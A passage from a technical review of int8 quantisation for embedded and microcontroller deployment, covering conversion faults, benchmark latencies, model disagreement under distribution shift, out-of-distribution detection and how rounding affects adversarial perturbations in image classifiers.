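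Leftover float32 operations are easy to miss because the conversion still succeeds in fallback mode. The converted model may then fail on an integer-only chip, or run slowly on a microcontroller without floating-point hardware. Strict integer-only conversion gives the developer an error during conversion instead.

Other faults appear when the developer builds the firmware. TFLite Micro requires a list, the operator resolver, of the operations to include in the program. A short list saves flash, but the model cannot run if one of its operations is missing. The model may also be too big for the board. Yadav tried to put a MobileNetV2 with 2.27 million parameters on a Raspberry Pi Pico H, which uses the RP2040 chip, but the weights alone exceeded the board's flash. On an ESP32-S3, the largest arena Yadav could reserve in internal SRAM was about 290 KB, so two of the models had to use external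 memory.

If the arena is too small, TFLite Micro reports an error at start-up. But *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) cautions that a program exceeding the available SRAM can fail silently or become unstable.

A model that runs out of memory with one runtime may fit with another. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) compares versions of MCUNet, a family of networks designed for microcontrollers, on an STM32H743. Some larger versions ran out of memory with TFLite Micro but worked with TinyEngine, which generates code for a specific model. Yadav also cites work by Lin and colleagues, who cut peak memory use by a factor of four to eight by processing the early layers one image patch at a time.

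A model that runs can still give wrong results. TFLite Micro may reuse the input's space in the arena, so a program that runs the same image twice must copy it in again before the second run. Yadav also found that a depthwise convolution routine in ESP-NN 1.3.1, the chip maker's optimised library for the ESP32-S3, wrote outside its own memory. The main model's outputs matched TensorFlow Lite's reference code only after Yadav patched the routine.

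### Latency on MLPerf Tiny and other tests

MLPerf Tiny sets rules for comparing speeds. Each test runs inference repeatedly for at least ten seconds and at least ten times, does this five times, and reports the median rate. The original tests time only the network, not preparation such as turning sound into features. In the closed division, everyone uses the same trained model and may quantise it with a supplied calibration set, but may not retrain it. The open division allows retraining and different models.

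Each model must also reach a minimum accuracy, which for the image classifier is 85% on 200 images. The reference model scores 86.5%, or 173 correct answers. The threshold catches a badly broken conversion, but 200 images are too few to measure a loss of one or two percentage points reliably.

The table shows times that Plumerai (2022) published for TFLite Micro on a 120 MHz Cortex-M4 processor with Arm's optimised library. The multiplication counts come from Zhang and colleagues, who used slightly different versions of the models.

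| Task | File size | Multiplications | TFLite Micro on a Cortex-M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 KB | 12.5 million | 376 ms |
| Person detection | 325 KB | 7.2 million | 336 ms |
| Keyword spotting | 52.5 KB | 2.7 million | 101 ms |
| Anomaly detection | 270 KB | 0.26 million | 8.5 ms |

Plumerai sells a competing runtime, so it has an interest in making TFLite Micro look slow. However, another company's official MLPerf results on an STM32L4R5 with the same processor type, clock speed and Arm library were similar, at 390 ms for image classification and 301 ms for person detection.

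File size is a poor guide to speed. The anomaly detector is almost three times as large as the image classifier but runs 44 times as fast, because its fully connected layers use each weight only once per inference, while a convolution applies the same weights at many positions in the image. The number of multiplications is a better but imperfect guide. On the SparkFun Edge, Zhang and colleagues found that one layer with 295,000 multiplications took 31 ms and another with 590,000 took 21 ms. The slower layer had too few input channels to make good use of the processor's parallel instructions.

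The most recent round on the MLPerf Tiny results page is version 1.3, from September 2025. Four participants submitted 70 results, according to MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs the benchmark. STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) reports more than 48 keyword inferences per second on a NUCLEO-U385RG-Q board, or less than 21 ms each. Dedicated accelerators are faster. In the previous round, Syntiant reported 1.5 ms for keyword spotting and 5.1 ms for image classification on its Core 2 chip.

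Version 1.3 also introduced a test closer to how many devices work. According to MLCommons, the device listens to a 20-minute recording with background noise and must detect the word "Marvin" each of the 50 times it occurs. The test includes preparing the sound and measures how much of the time the processor is busy.

The choice of chip can matter as much as the choice of model. Yadav ran the same int8 MobileNetV2, with about 418,000 parameters and 96×96 images, on two cheap boards. It took 152.7 ms on an ESP32-S3 at 240 MHz and 1.80 seconds on an RP2040 at 133 MHz. Clock speed accounts for a factor of 1.8 in this nearly twelvefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the ESP32-S3's optimised routines, since the RP2040 build had no hardware acceleration. The difference in energy was smaller, with the ESP32-S3 using 16.3 millijoules above idle and the RP2040 using 27.3.

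### The tools in 2026

TensorFlow's converter can convert and quantise a model in one step, and the five modes above are its settings. Google now develops separate tools for conversion and quantisation. The old TensorFlow Lite packages receive only critical security and stability updates, according to Google's LiteRT repository.

The first step is to produce a float32 .tflite file. Wang and colleagues describe LiteRT Torch, a library that converts PyTorch models directly, while JAX models go through a bridge to TensorFlow. The AI Edge Quantizer, which Google has renamed LiteRT Quantizer, then quantises the model. Its Python package is now litert-quantizer, and the old repository no longer receives updates, but Google's *litert-torch 0.9.2* still depends on the quantiser under its old name. Google's *LiteRT CLI 101* presents a single command-line program for converting, quantising and benchmarking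 models.

The new quantiser takes a float32 .tflite file and a recipe, which specifies how to treat each type of operation. Google recommends dynamic quantisation for CPUs and GPUs, and calibrated integer quantisation for neural processors. The quantiser's command-line tool handles only recipes that need no calibration, so anyone making a full-integer model has to use the Python interface. Operations that the recipe does not cover stay in float32, so a developer should check the quantised model for them.

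Quantisation-aware training needs a different tool because it happens before conversion. One option is Qwix, a library that can train with simulated rounding and export full-integer LiteRT models, according to its *ODML Quantization* documentation.

The quantiser supports 4-bit and 2-bit weights, but its integer activations are either 8 or 16 bits. It can combine 4-bit weights with int8 activations, which would reduce a million weights from 1 MB at 8 bits each to 500 KB. Its 2-bit recipe leaves activations in floating point and gives each block of 32 to 256 weights its own scale. All ten standard recipes work for fully connected layers, but only eight work for ordinary convolutions and four for the depthwise convolutions in MobileNets. Google describes the quantiser as a tool for mobile CPUs, GPUs and neural processors, so a developer who wants 4-bit weights on a microcontroller should first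 check that its runtime supports them.

### Pruning and weight clustering

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, usually while training continues so that the remaining weights can adapt. Weight clustering makes groups of weights share a value. With 16 shared values, for example, a 4-bit index can identify each weight's value.

Pruning and weight clustering do not necessarily save memory on the device. In an ordinary int8 file, a zero or a shared value takes one byte, like any other weight. The file compresses well for download, but it takes less flash only if the runtime can read a sparse or indexed format. Pruning saves time only if the software can skip the zeros. Removing whole channels avoids both problems because the layers become smaller, though accuracy may fall further. MLPerf Tiny permits quantisation in both divisions but pruning only in the open one, because pruning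 changes the model. Pruning and clustering can be combined with quantisation, and both also alter the network's response to adversarial inputs.

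## Checking the converted model on ordinary, shifted and unfamiliar inputs

A converted model can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) converted a ResNet-20 that sorts CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten classes. On 10,000 test images, the accuracy of the int8 TensorFlow Lite model differed from the original's by 0.04 percentage points, or four images, but the two models predicted different labels for 456 images. Up to 226 of these could be images that the original classified correctly and the int8 model did not.

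Inputs on which the original and converted models give different predictions are called disagreements. Counting them doesn't require correct labels, so a developer can use unlabelled images from the device's own camera. The developer needs a fair number of images, because even if 300 produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Three versions of one model

A useful test compares the original network, the float32 .tflite file and the int8 .tflite file on the same inputs. The float32 file is the unquantised baseline, and it shows how much conversion alone changes the results, since the converter merges some layers and the runtime uses different code. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers lost one to two points of accuracy on phones before any quantisation.

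All three versions should run on the whole test set. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images and again on the full 50,000. Accuracy on the smaller set was 9.77 points too high on average, and in three comparisons the smaller set reversed the sign of quantisation's measured effect.

If the developer gives all three versions the same prepared arrays, the test will miss faults in the code that prepares images on the device. Qiu and colleagues introduced such faults one at a time into phone apps that classify ImageNet photographs.

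| Fault in preparing the image | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3 points |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19 points |
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20 points |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 points |

None of these faults causes an error message. With the wrong pixel scale, for example, the network receives a washed-out picture but still recognises many objects, so the app seems to work. Even a legitimate choice can matter more than quantisation. In Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping lowered the score by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as quantisation did. The developer can find such a fault by saving the array that the device passes to the model and comparing it with the array that the training code produces from the same photograph.

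### Comparing layer by layer

If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the next step is to compare the layers in between. ML-EXray, the tool that Qiu and colleagues built, records every layer's output on the device and in a trusted reference version. For each layer it computes

normalised error = root-mean-square difference / (largest output − smallest output)

A small error that changes gradually from layer to layer suggests ordinary rounding, while a sudden jump suggests a fault in the layer where it occurs.

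On a Pixel 4 phone, an int8 MobileNetV2 had 0% accuracy, and its error jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution. TensorFlow Lite has two versions of many operations, a fast one for normal use and a slow reference one for debugging. With the reference versions, the error stayed below 10% in every layer and the network worked again, so the fault was in the fast code. MobileNetV3 also had 0% accuracy, but switching to the reference code did not help. Its error peaked at the average pooling layers, which MobileNetV2 doesn't have inside its blocks.

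Qiu and colleagues reported both faults to TensorFlow's developers in 2021. Similar faults still occur. The routine that Yadav had to patch on the ESP32-S3 in 2026 was also a depthwise convolution, and later checks found three more defects in the same library.

This method is harder to use on a microcontroller. The layer-by-layer log for MobileNetV2 took 51 MB on the phone, and a microcontroller overwrites old activations in its arena during inference. The developer would have to stop inference after a chosen layer and send that layer's output to a PC.

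Measuring the error in each layer helps to find a broken layer but may be a poor way to predict lost accuracy. Shin quantised a network and compared 21 layers by their ratio of signal to rounding noise. The ratio had almost no rank correlation (−0.03) with the change in accuracy. Developers often use such rankings to decide which layers to keep at higher precision, but this result gives little support for doing so.

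### The same int8 model on different chips

An int8 model's outputs can differ by one quantisation step from chip to chip. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, but chips may rescale and round that total slightly differently.

Shin ran one int8 ResNet-50, with fixed scales, on several processors. Most of the tests used ONNX Runtime, an alternative to LiteRT. Two Arm chips with the same integer code gave the same labels for all 1,000 images, but pairs of processors with different integer code gave matching labels for only 958 to 965. The float32 model's labels matched across every pair.

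Little of this showed up in the accuracy figures. On one Nvidia board, the graphics processor scored 76.2% and the CPU 75.0%, although they disagreed on 39 images. Shin also tried a Qualcomm accelerator, which accepted the model without reporting an error but did not use its scales. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, and using Qualcomm's own quantisation tool restored it to 73.5%.

Results for TensorFlow Lite on Arm chips were more reassuring. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran int8 versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 on two Raspberry Pi models. The newer Pi's Cortex-A76 has an instruction for 8-bit products that the older Pi's Cortex-A72 lacks, so the runtime used different code on each. The two Pis still produced byte-identical outputs for all 500 images tested on each network.

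The two studies appear to conflict over the older Cortex-A53. With ONNX Runtime, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that it matched the A76 exactly on a small network, whereas in Shin's test the two chips disagreed on 35 of 1,000 images. The software builds may explain the difference. Shin found perfect agreement when the code was the same, and Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra concluded that the ONNX Runtime package on their older boards used the same basic code for every Arm chip. But their TensorFlow Lite test shows that different code can also give identical results. Shin had one device of each type, so neither study shows how common mismatches are.

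Intel processors have a further source of error. According to Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, an older Intel instruction multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in pairs, and clips any sum too large for 16 bits. Hu and colleagues ran their TensorFlow Lite models on an Intel server, so their disagreement counts may not be exactly the same on a phone or a microcontroller.

Yadav's patched ESP32-S3 matched TensorFlow Lite's reference code exactly, but the RP2040's outputs differed from it, starting at the global average pooling layer. The PC interpreter that produced all of Yadav's accuracy figures also differed from the reference code. Accuracy measured on a PC is therefore only an estimate of accuracy on the microcontroller. A developer can check for differences by running stored test inputs on the board and comparing the results with stored reference outputs.

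### When activations leave their calibrated range

Shifted inputs can push activations beyond their calibrated range. The int8 model then clips them to the maximum and loses differences between them that the float32 model keeps. Qiu and colleagues note that too small a calibration set can cause clipping even on normal data.

Weak activations cause the opposite problem. Suppose a layer has a range of 0 to 1.5 and fog reduces all its activations to a tenth of their usual size. They would lie between 0 and 0.15 and use only about 26 of the 256 grid points. Nothing would be clipped, but the rounding would be ten times as coarse relative to the values.

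Hu and colleagues measured how much shifted inputs matter, using four ordinary test sets and 38 shifted ones. The shifted sets contained corrupted digits and photographs, wildlife pictures from new camera locations, and reviews from other websites. They converted eight networks with TensorFlow Lite and with CoreML, Apple's equivalent, mostly in both 8-bit and 16-bit forms.

CoreML's int8 ResNet-20 was 0.36 points more accurate than the original on ordinary photographs and 2.67 points less accurate on photographs with Gaussian noise. The 3.03-point difference between these two changes was the largest effect on accuracy. The int8 TensorFlow Lite version lost 0.35 points on the same noisy photographs.

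The converted model disagreed with the original more often on shifted data than on ordinary data in 241 of 294 comparisons. The largest increase was in TensorFlow Lite, where an int8 version of LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, disagreed with the original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and on 542 foggy ones.

Clipping can't be the only reason for this increase, because the float16 version of LeNet-1 has no calibrated ranges and its disagreements also rose, from 9 to 133. Fog probably leaves more images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small numerical change can alter the label. Clipping or coarser rounding may explain why the int8 model's disagreements rose more, but Hu and colleagues did not measure either directly.

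The results for int8 TensorFlow Lite models also vary by dataset. Every real corruption of the digits led to more disagreements between the converted and original models, but on CIFAR-10 only 5 of 38 cases did. One converted CIFAR-10 network gave different predictions from its original on 514 ordinary photographs and 57 foggy ones. It is hard to see why fog would reduce disagreements so much, so the figure of 514 may reflect a fault in the conversion or the test.

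The quantised model was the more accurate of the two in 86 of 292 cases on the digits and CIFAR-10, which Hu and colleagues see as support for the idea that quantisation can make networks more robust to attack. This evidence is weak. About three-quarters of the gains were 0.1 percentage points or less, which is at most ten images in 10,000. When rounding changes many predictions, some will change from wrong to right by chance. Accuracy under random corruption is also a poor measure of robustness to deliberate attack.

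### The top-two margin as a warning sign

Most disagreements occur on inputs the model was unsure about. Hu and colleagues tested four measures of uncertainty, and the best was usually the margin, which is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the second most likely. For example, probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 give a margin of 0.03.

They trained a simple classifier to recognise disagreements from the margin alone and measured it by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen disagreement above a randomly chosen input on which the models agree. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For the image networks, AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and was above 0.9 for most.

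These tests used equal numbers of disagreements and other inputs, but disagreements are much rarer on a device. The paper's figures for ResNet-20 allow a rough estimate of the effect, using the top probability instead of the margin. For 536 of the 10,000 images, at least one converted version disagreed with the original. Flagging every image with a top probability below 0.8 would catch 426 of these, but would also flag about 7.6% of the remaining images, roughly 720 false alarms. That could be acceptable if the device can take another picture.

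The rule would miss the other 110 disagreements. Hu and colleagues also found disagreements with margins above 0.95, including 226 on CIFAR-10, and all came from int8 TensorFlow Lite models. They suggest that quantisation moved the class boundary a long way in some regions. Ordinary rounding rarely overturns such a confident prediction, so a faulty operation is also possible. Comparing the original and converted models layer by layer on these images could help find it.

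Retraining on the disagreements did not solve the problem. For a ResNet-50 that identifies animals, it removed 445 of 469 disagreements but created 438 new ones. Quantisation-aware training worked better, reducing disagreements for TensorFlow Lite models on shifted data. In 10 of 12 cases, the average accuracy change was no larger than with standard training. One of the two exceptions was the int8 TensorFlow Lite version of ResNet-20, whose average change grew from 0.20 to 0.77 points.

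### Losses concentrated in a few classes

Average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one class. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, quantised a MobileNetV2 50 times, each time with a different random calibration set, and recorded its accuracy on individual ImageNet classes. The table shows averages over the 50 runs.

| | 8 bits | 6 bits |
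|---|---|---|
| All classes | 72.0% | 70.2% |
| Class 5 | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Class 6 | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Class 7 | 62.0% | 65.7% |

The network lost 1.8 points overall but 8.4 points on class 6, while class 7 improved. ImageNet's test data has 50 images per class, so the loss on class 6 amounts to about four images.

Accuracy on single classes also depended more on the calibration set than overall accuracy did. With 1,024 calibration images at 6 bits, the standard deviation across the 50 runs was 0.07 points for overall accuracy and 2.77 points for one class. Giving a class more calibration images did not reliably improve its accuracy.

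At 8 bits, the variation was much smaller. The standard deviation was at most 1.44 points among the ten classes in Yuan and colleagues' table, which is less than the effect of one photograph on a class's accuracy. Most of their experiments used 4 or 6 bits, and they changed the calibration images, not the test images, so the results do not show that int8 models fail on shifted inputs. They are still a reason to count errors and disagreements class by class, especially if one class matters more than the others.

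### Eight bits and four bits under shift

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, tested how int8 models handle a change of image source. They used Office-31, a collection of pictures of 31 kinds of office object. They tested five ResNets, trained on product photographs from Amazon's website, on pictures from a webcam and a digital SLR camera. PyTorch's post-training quantisation lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on the new sources and 1.5 points on the Amazon photographs, so in this test it did no extra damage when the image source changed. The difference between the two averages is too small to mean much, because the Amazon test set had only about 280 images.

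Other kinds of compression did worse. Shen and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 to about half its size by removing whole filters, and it lost 2 points on Amazon photographs but 13 on the new sources. They also tried distillation, training a smaller ResNet-18 to imitate the ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 scored about 13 points below the ResNet-50 on the new sources. They conclude that post-training quantisation is the best choice when a quarter of the original size is small enough.

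The comparison with pruning may overstate quantisation's advantage. The original ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet, but the paper says the pruned ones were retrained "from scratch" on Office-31, which has only 4,110 images. If that is literally true, the pruned networks lost the benefit of ImageNet as well as some of their filters. The distilled network should also be compared with an ordinary ResNet-18, which did only about 5 points better on these two sources and almost the same across all six pairs of training and test sources (68.6% and 68.8%).

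With fewer bits, accuracy can fall much more on shifted inputs. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits and tested them on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions. The reduction lowered the accuracy of DeiT-small, a transformer network, by 0.9 points on clean images and by 5.62 points, from 39.46% to 33.84%, at the strongest level of contrast corruption.

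The table shows this result alongside the int8 tests. The first two rows come from experiments by Hu and Shen and their colleagues, and the last two from *Recti-Q*.

| Network and format | Change on ordinary inputs | Average change on shifted inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, int8 | +0.04 points | −0.1 points | 19 corruptions |
| Five ResNets, int8 | −1.5 points | −1.2 points | two new image sources |
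| DeiT-small, 4-bit weights | −0.9 points | −4.5 points | four severe corruptions |
| DeiT-small, 3-bit weights | −6.2 points | −21.9 points | four severe corruptions |

The rows differ in more than the number of bits. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose the most damaging corruptions, so their averages are higher than a full set of corruptions would give. They also quantised only the weights, so activation clipping did not contribute to the losses. A full-integer model could have errors from both weight quantisation and activation clipping.

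*Recti-Q* also reports that a "quantised" ResNet-50 was almost as robust as the original, losing 0.15 points under impulse noise. This is almost no evidence of how well a quantised ResNet-50 would cope with corruption, because the network had barely been compressed. Its ImageNet version shrank from 97.79 MB to 91.02 MB, while DeiT-small shrank from 84.17 MB to 26.16 MB. The saving of about 7 MB is what one would expect from quantising only the last layer, which has 2,048 × 1,000 weights. On a second dataset with seven classes, that layer is tiny, and the ResNet-50's size did not change.

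The same problem affects the remedy that gives *Recti-Q* its name. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues leave the quantised network as it is and train a small correction to its last layer on clean images:

output = W·u + (α/r)·B·A·u

u is the list of features that reaches the last layer, and W is the layer's quantised weights. A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. For DeiT-small, the correction added 0.34 MB and raised accuracy under contrast corruption from 33.84% to 36.52%, recovering nearly half of the accuracy lost to quantisation.

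On the barely quantised ResNet-50, however, the correction raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.68% to 27.04%. The float32 model scored 19.83%, so quantisation had lowered accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, and most of the gain must have come from the extra training. The extra training may also explain some of DeiT-small's improvement, and adding the correction to the float32 model would have shown how much.

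### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

A classifier has to choose one of its known classes even when the object belongs to none of them. To avoid this, a developer can add a detector that rejects inputs with a suspicious score. The simplest detector uses the top softmax probability and rejects anything below a threshold. Another uses the energy score, which the device calculates from the outputs zᵢ that go into softmax:

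energy = −log Σ exp(zᵢ)

Unfamiliar inputs tend to have a higher energy score. This score is less prone than softmax to overconfidence on them, according to *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection* (Singhal and Srinivasan, 2024).

Conversion to int8 can impair both detectors. An int8 softmax has a maximum output of about 0.996, so a threshold of 0.998 that worked in float32 would reject every input. Float32 probabilities of 0.9985 and 0.99999 also become the same number, so a detector that relied on the difference would stop working. The energy score is computed from the logits instead of the softmax output, but the logits have their own int8 scale and calibrated range. If the logits have a step of 0.1, the energy of a confident prediction also changes in steps of about 0.1. Any logit above the calibrated maximum is clipped.

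The developer should therefore choose the threshold again using scores from the int8 model. A fair test would give the float32 and int8 versions the same images of known classes and unknown objects. If each threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images, the developer can compare how many unknown objects each version wrongly accepts.

Singhal and Srinivasan built a detector for int8 models but did not make this comparison. The detector runs the network many times on the same image, leaving out a different random selection of weights each time, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each class's score. If the likely range of a class's score lies entirely above a threshold, the detector accepts that class. If no class is clearly above the threshold, it usually rejects the image.

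An int8 ResNet-50 correctly classified 72% of 100 ordinary test images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, and its float32 original 73%. With 50 runs per image, the detector rejected 23 images, 15 of which the int8 model had misclassified. Accuracy on the accepted images was 85.7%. For an int8 EfficientNet-B0, the detector rejected 19 images, 15 of them misclassified.

The tests on corrupted images are less convincing. They used only 20 images for each type and strength of corruption, and with Gaussian noise the detector rejected 19. The results for ResNet-50 under mild corruption are also identical to those for EfficientNet-B0 under severe corruption, so at least one of these tables must be wrong. A corrupted picture of an apple still belongs to a known class, so the tests don't show whether the detector would reject an unknown object.

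Fifty runs on one image would take about 7.6 seconds on the ESP32-S3 and 90 seconds on the RP2040, at the speeds Yadav measured for a small MobileNetV2. A detector based on the top probability or the energy score needs only one run.

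## What rounding does to an adversarial perturbation

Rounding can discard differences smaller than a grid step, and an adversarial perturbation consists of very small differences, so an int8 network might be harder to fool than the float32 network it came from. But rounding can also enlarge a small difference by sending two nearby values to different grid points.

### The neuron under attack

The neuron with inputs 0.60 and 0.20 has weights of about 0.50 and −0.80. Its output is 40.56 grid steps above zero, which the device rounds to 41. To raise the output, an attacker increases the first input and decreases the second, because the second weight is negative. To lower it, the attacker does the opposite.

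| First input | Second input | Output before rounding | Stored output | Change before rounding | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1/255 | −1/255 | 41.42 | 41 | +0.87 | 0 |
| −1/255 | +1/255 | 39.69 | 40 | −0.87 | −1 |
| −1/255 | unchanged | 40.23 | 40 | −0.33 | −1 |
| +8/255 | −8/255 | 47.48 | 47 | +6.92 | +6 |
| −8/255 | +8/255 | 33.64 | 34 | −6.92 | −7 |

In the first row, rounding removes the effect of the perturbation and the output stays at 41. The opposite perturbation lowers the output by a full step, while the real change is 0.87 of a step. Lowering the first input alone also lowers the output by a full step, three times the real change, because 40.56 is just above the rounding threshold of 40.5.

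Rounding moves the original and perturbed outputs by at most half a step each, so it can add or remove at most one step of change. That is enough to erase a change of 0.87 of a step, but a change of 6.92 steps is still six or seven steps after rounding. Int8 rounding can therefore erase changes of about one step, but not changes as large as the usual test budget of eight.

Most neurons have more than two inputs, and small changes to those inputs add up. If a first-layer filter has 27 weights with an average size of 0.2, moving every pixel value by 1/255 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 5.4/255, or 3.6 steps on the same output grid.

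Rounding does not shrink perturbations on average. If outputs are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.1 of a step has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming a full step, so the average change is still 0.1 of a step. An attacker who knows the grid can look for changes that cross a rounding threshold.

A coarser grid increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. With only four bits for the neuron's output, each step is 0.1, or 17 int8 steps. Rounding then removes the perturbation in the last row of the table, but the one above it raises the output by a full step, about two and a half times the real change of 0.041.

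Rounding the weights has a different effect. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, split the total change in a layer's output into three parts:

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

Let W be the layer's weights, ΔW their rounding error, x the input and Δx the perturbation. Rounding and the attack together change the output by WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx. For the neuron whose inputs change by +8/255 and −8/255, these terms are 0.0408, −0.0014 and −0.00007. Only the last term depends on both the rounding and the attack, and it is much smaller than the other two, so rounding the weights to int8 hardly changes how far a perturbation moves the output. Rounding also shifts the output on its own, which can bring an input closer to the boundary between two classes or take it further away.

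### Growth from layer to layer

A perturbation that is small in the image may be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, used this to explain why their quantised networks were easier to fool than the full-precision originals. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 photographs and recorded the first layer's activations in a Wide ResNet, which has many channels per layer. They then measured the relative distance between the activations A for the original image and A′ for the attacked one, with and without 3-bit rounding:

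D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Rounding reduced this distance for small perturbations but increased it when ε was above about 3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is past that point even in the first layer.

The reduction in D at small ε probably depends on where the activations lie. The grid ran from 0 to 6 in steps of about 0.86, so any activation that stayed below 0.43 was rounded to 0 with or without the perturbation. If the activations were spread evenly between grid points, rounding would increase D, because the L2 norm squares each change, and the few changes rounded up to a full step would outweigh the many rounded down to zero.

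In a second network, VGG-16, Lin and colleagues found that D grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. They describe this growth with the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. For a network f with layers φ₁ to φ_L, the constants multiply:

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) × Lip(φ₂) × … × Lip(φ_L)

If each of 20 layers can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of up to 1.3, the whole network can enlarge it by a factor of up to about 190. Actual growth is usually lower, because the direction that one layer enlarges most is rarely the one that the next layer enlarges most.

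Perturbations also grow in float32 networks, so growth alone can't explain why quantisation would make a network weaker. Rounding has to add to that growth, and it can add at most one step to each change. In int8, one more step makes little difference once a perturbation has grown to dozens of steps, but with three bits a single step is a seventh of the whole range. The amplification argument is therefore much stronger for very coarse grids than for int8, and Lin and colleagues tested quantisation only at five bits or fewer.

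Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, apply the argument to language models on local devices and add that the perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other at every layer. In the neuron example, rounding erased one perturbation and enlarged its opposite, so the example gives no reason to expect reinforcement in general.

### Limiting each layer's gain

Lin and colleagues' remedy, which they call Defensive Quantization, is to train the network so that no layer enlarges a perturbation. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the perturbation can't grow, and rounding has a better chance of removing it. Calculating the constants exactly during training would take too long, so they add a penalty to the loss:

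loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix leaves L2 distances unchanged.

The table shows the Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Lin and colleagues used the straight-through estimator to obtain gradients.

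| Activations | Ordinary training | With the penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 9.0% | 51.3% |

Quantisation made the network much easier to fool after ordinary training, but slightly harder to fool after training with the penalty. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which on its own raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points. Quantisation added at most 2.7 more.

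Under PGD at 8/255, a network with the penalty and 1-bit activations had an accuracy of only 4%, compared with 1% for the ordinary full-precision network. The method helped more when combined with adversarial training on PGD examples, raising accuracy from 44% to 50%.

Lin and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results contradict their claim that the method consistently helps against attacks built on a separate network. At 8/255, accuracy under transferred PGD examples fell from 64% to 50% when they added Defensive Quantization to ordinary training. On a dataset of house numbers, it rose only from 58% to 60%.

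The penalty limits growth in L2 distance, whereas the attack budget limits the change to each pixel. Suppose a first-layer filter has 27 equal weights and an L2 length of 1. Each weight is about 0.19, and they add up to 5.2. If an attacker moves every pixel by 8/255, the filter's output can change by 0.16. On a grid from 0 to 6, that is a fifth of a step at three bits but about seven steps at eight bits. Even if the training works as intended, int8 rounding would remove little of this change.

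### Coarse weights and distant boundaries

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, 2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at weights instead of activations. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. More precise weights allow smaller regions, and a point in a small region is closer to a boundary on average. Using fewer bits per weight should therefore leave the average input further from the nearest boundary.

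To turn this into a formula, they assume that the regions are regular simplices, the equivalent of equilateral triangles in many dimensions. All regions have the same size, and the inputs are spread evenly inside them. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is then roughly the region's volume divided by its surface area. Using an earlier result on how finely a network with q-bit weights can divide a space of n dimensions, they set each edge to √n · 2⁻q and obtain

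average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

Every bit removed from the weights doubles this distance. The same assumptions also give a lower limit on accuracy. If h is the greatest distance that any point in a region can have from its nearest boundary, then an attack that moves each input by a distance ε, measured in L2, leaves at least this share of the correct classifications intact:

(1 − ε/h)ⁿ

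The formula gives distances that are far too small. For 28×28 images and 8-bit weights, the average distance is about 0.00000013. Changing one pixel by one level moves the image 0.0039, about 31,000 times as far, yet ordinary digit classifiers easily withstand that change. Gorsline and colleagues present the model as a worst case and acknowledge that real networks do much better. They suggest that uneven regions and unevenly distributed data may account for some of the difference.

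Tests of the predicted trend used small networks with 100 hidden neurons, handwritten digits, weights of 1 to 10 bits and FGSM attacks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the number of bits made almost no difference to accuracy. More bits improved accuracy under weaker attacks because the network could separate similar digits more precisely, while fewer bits improved it under stronger ones. The crossover depends on the data, and for points on two interlocking spirals it was 0.125.

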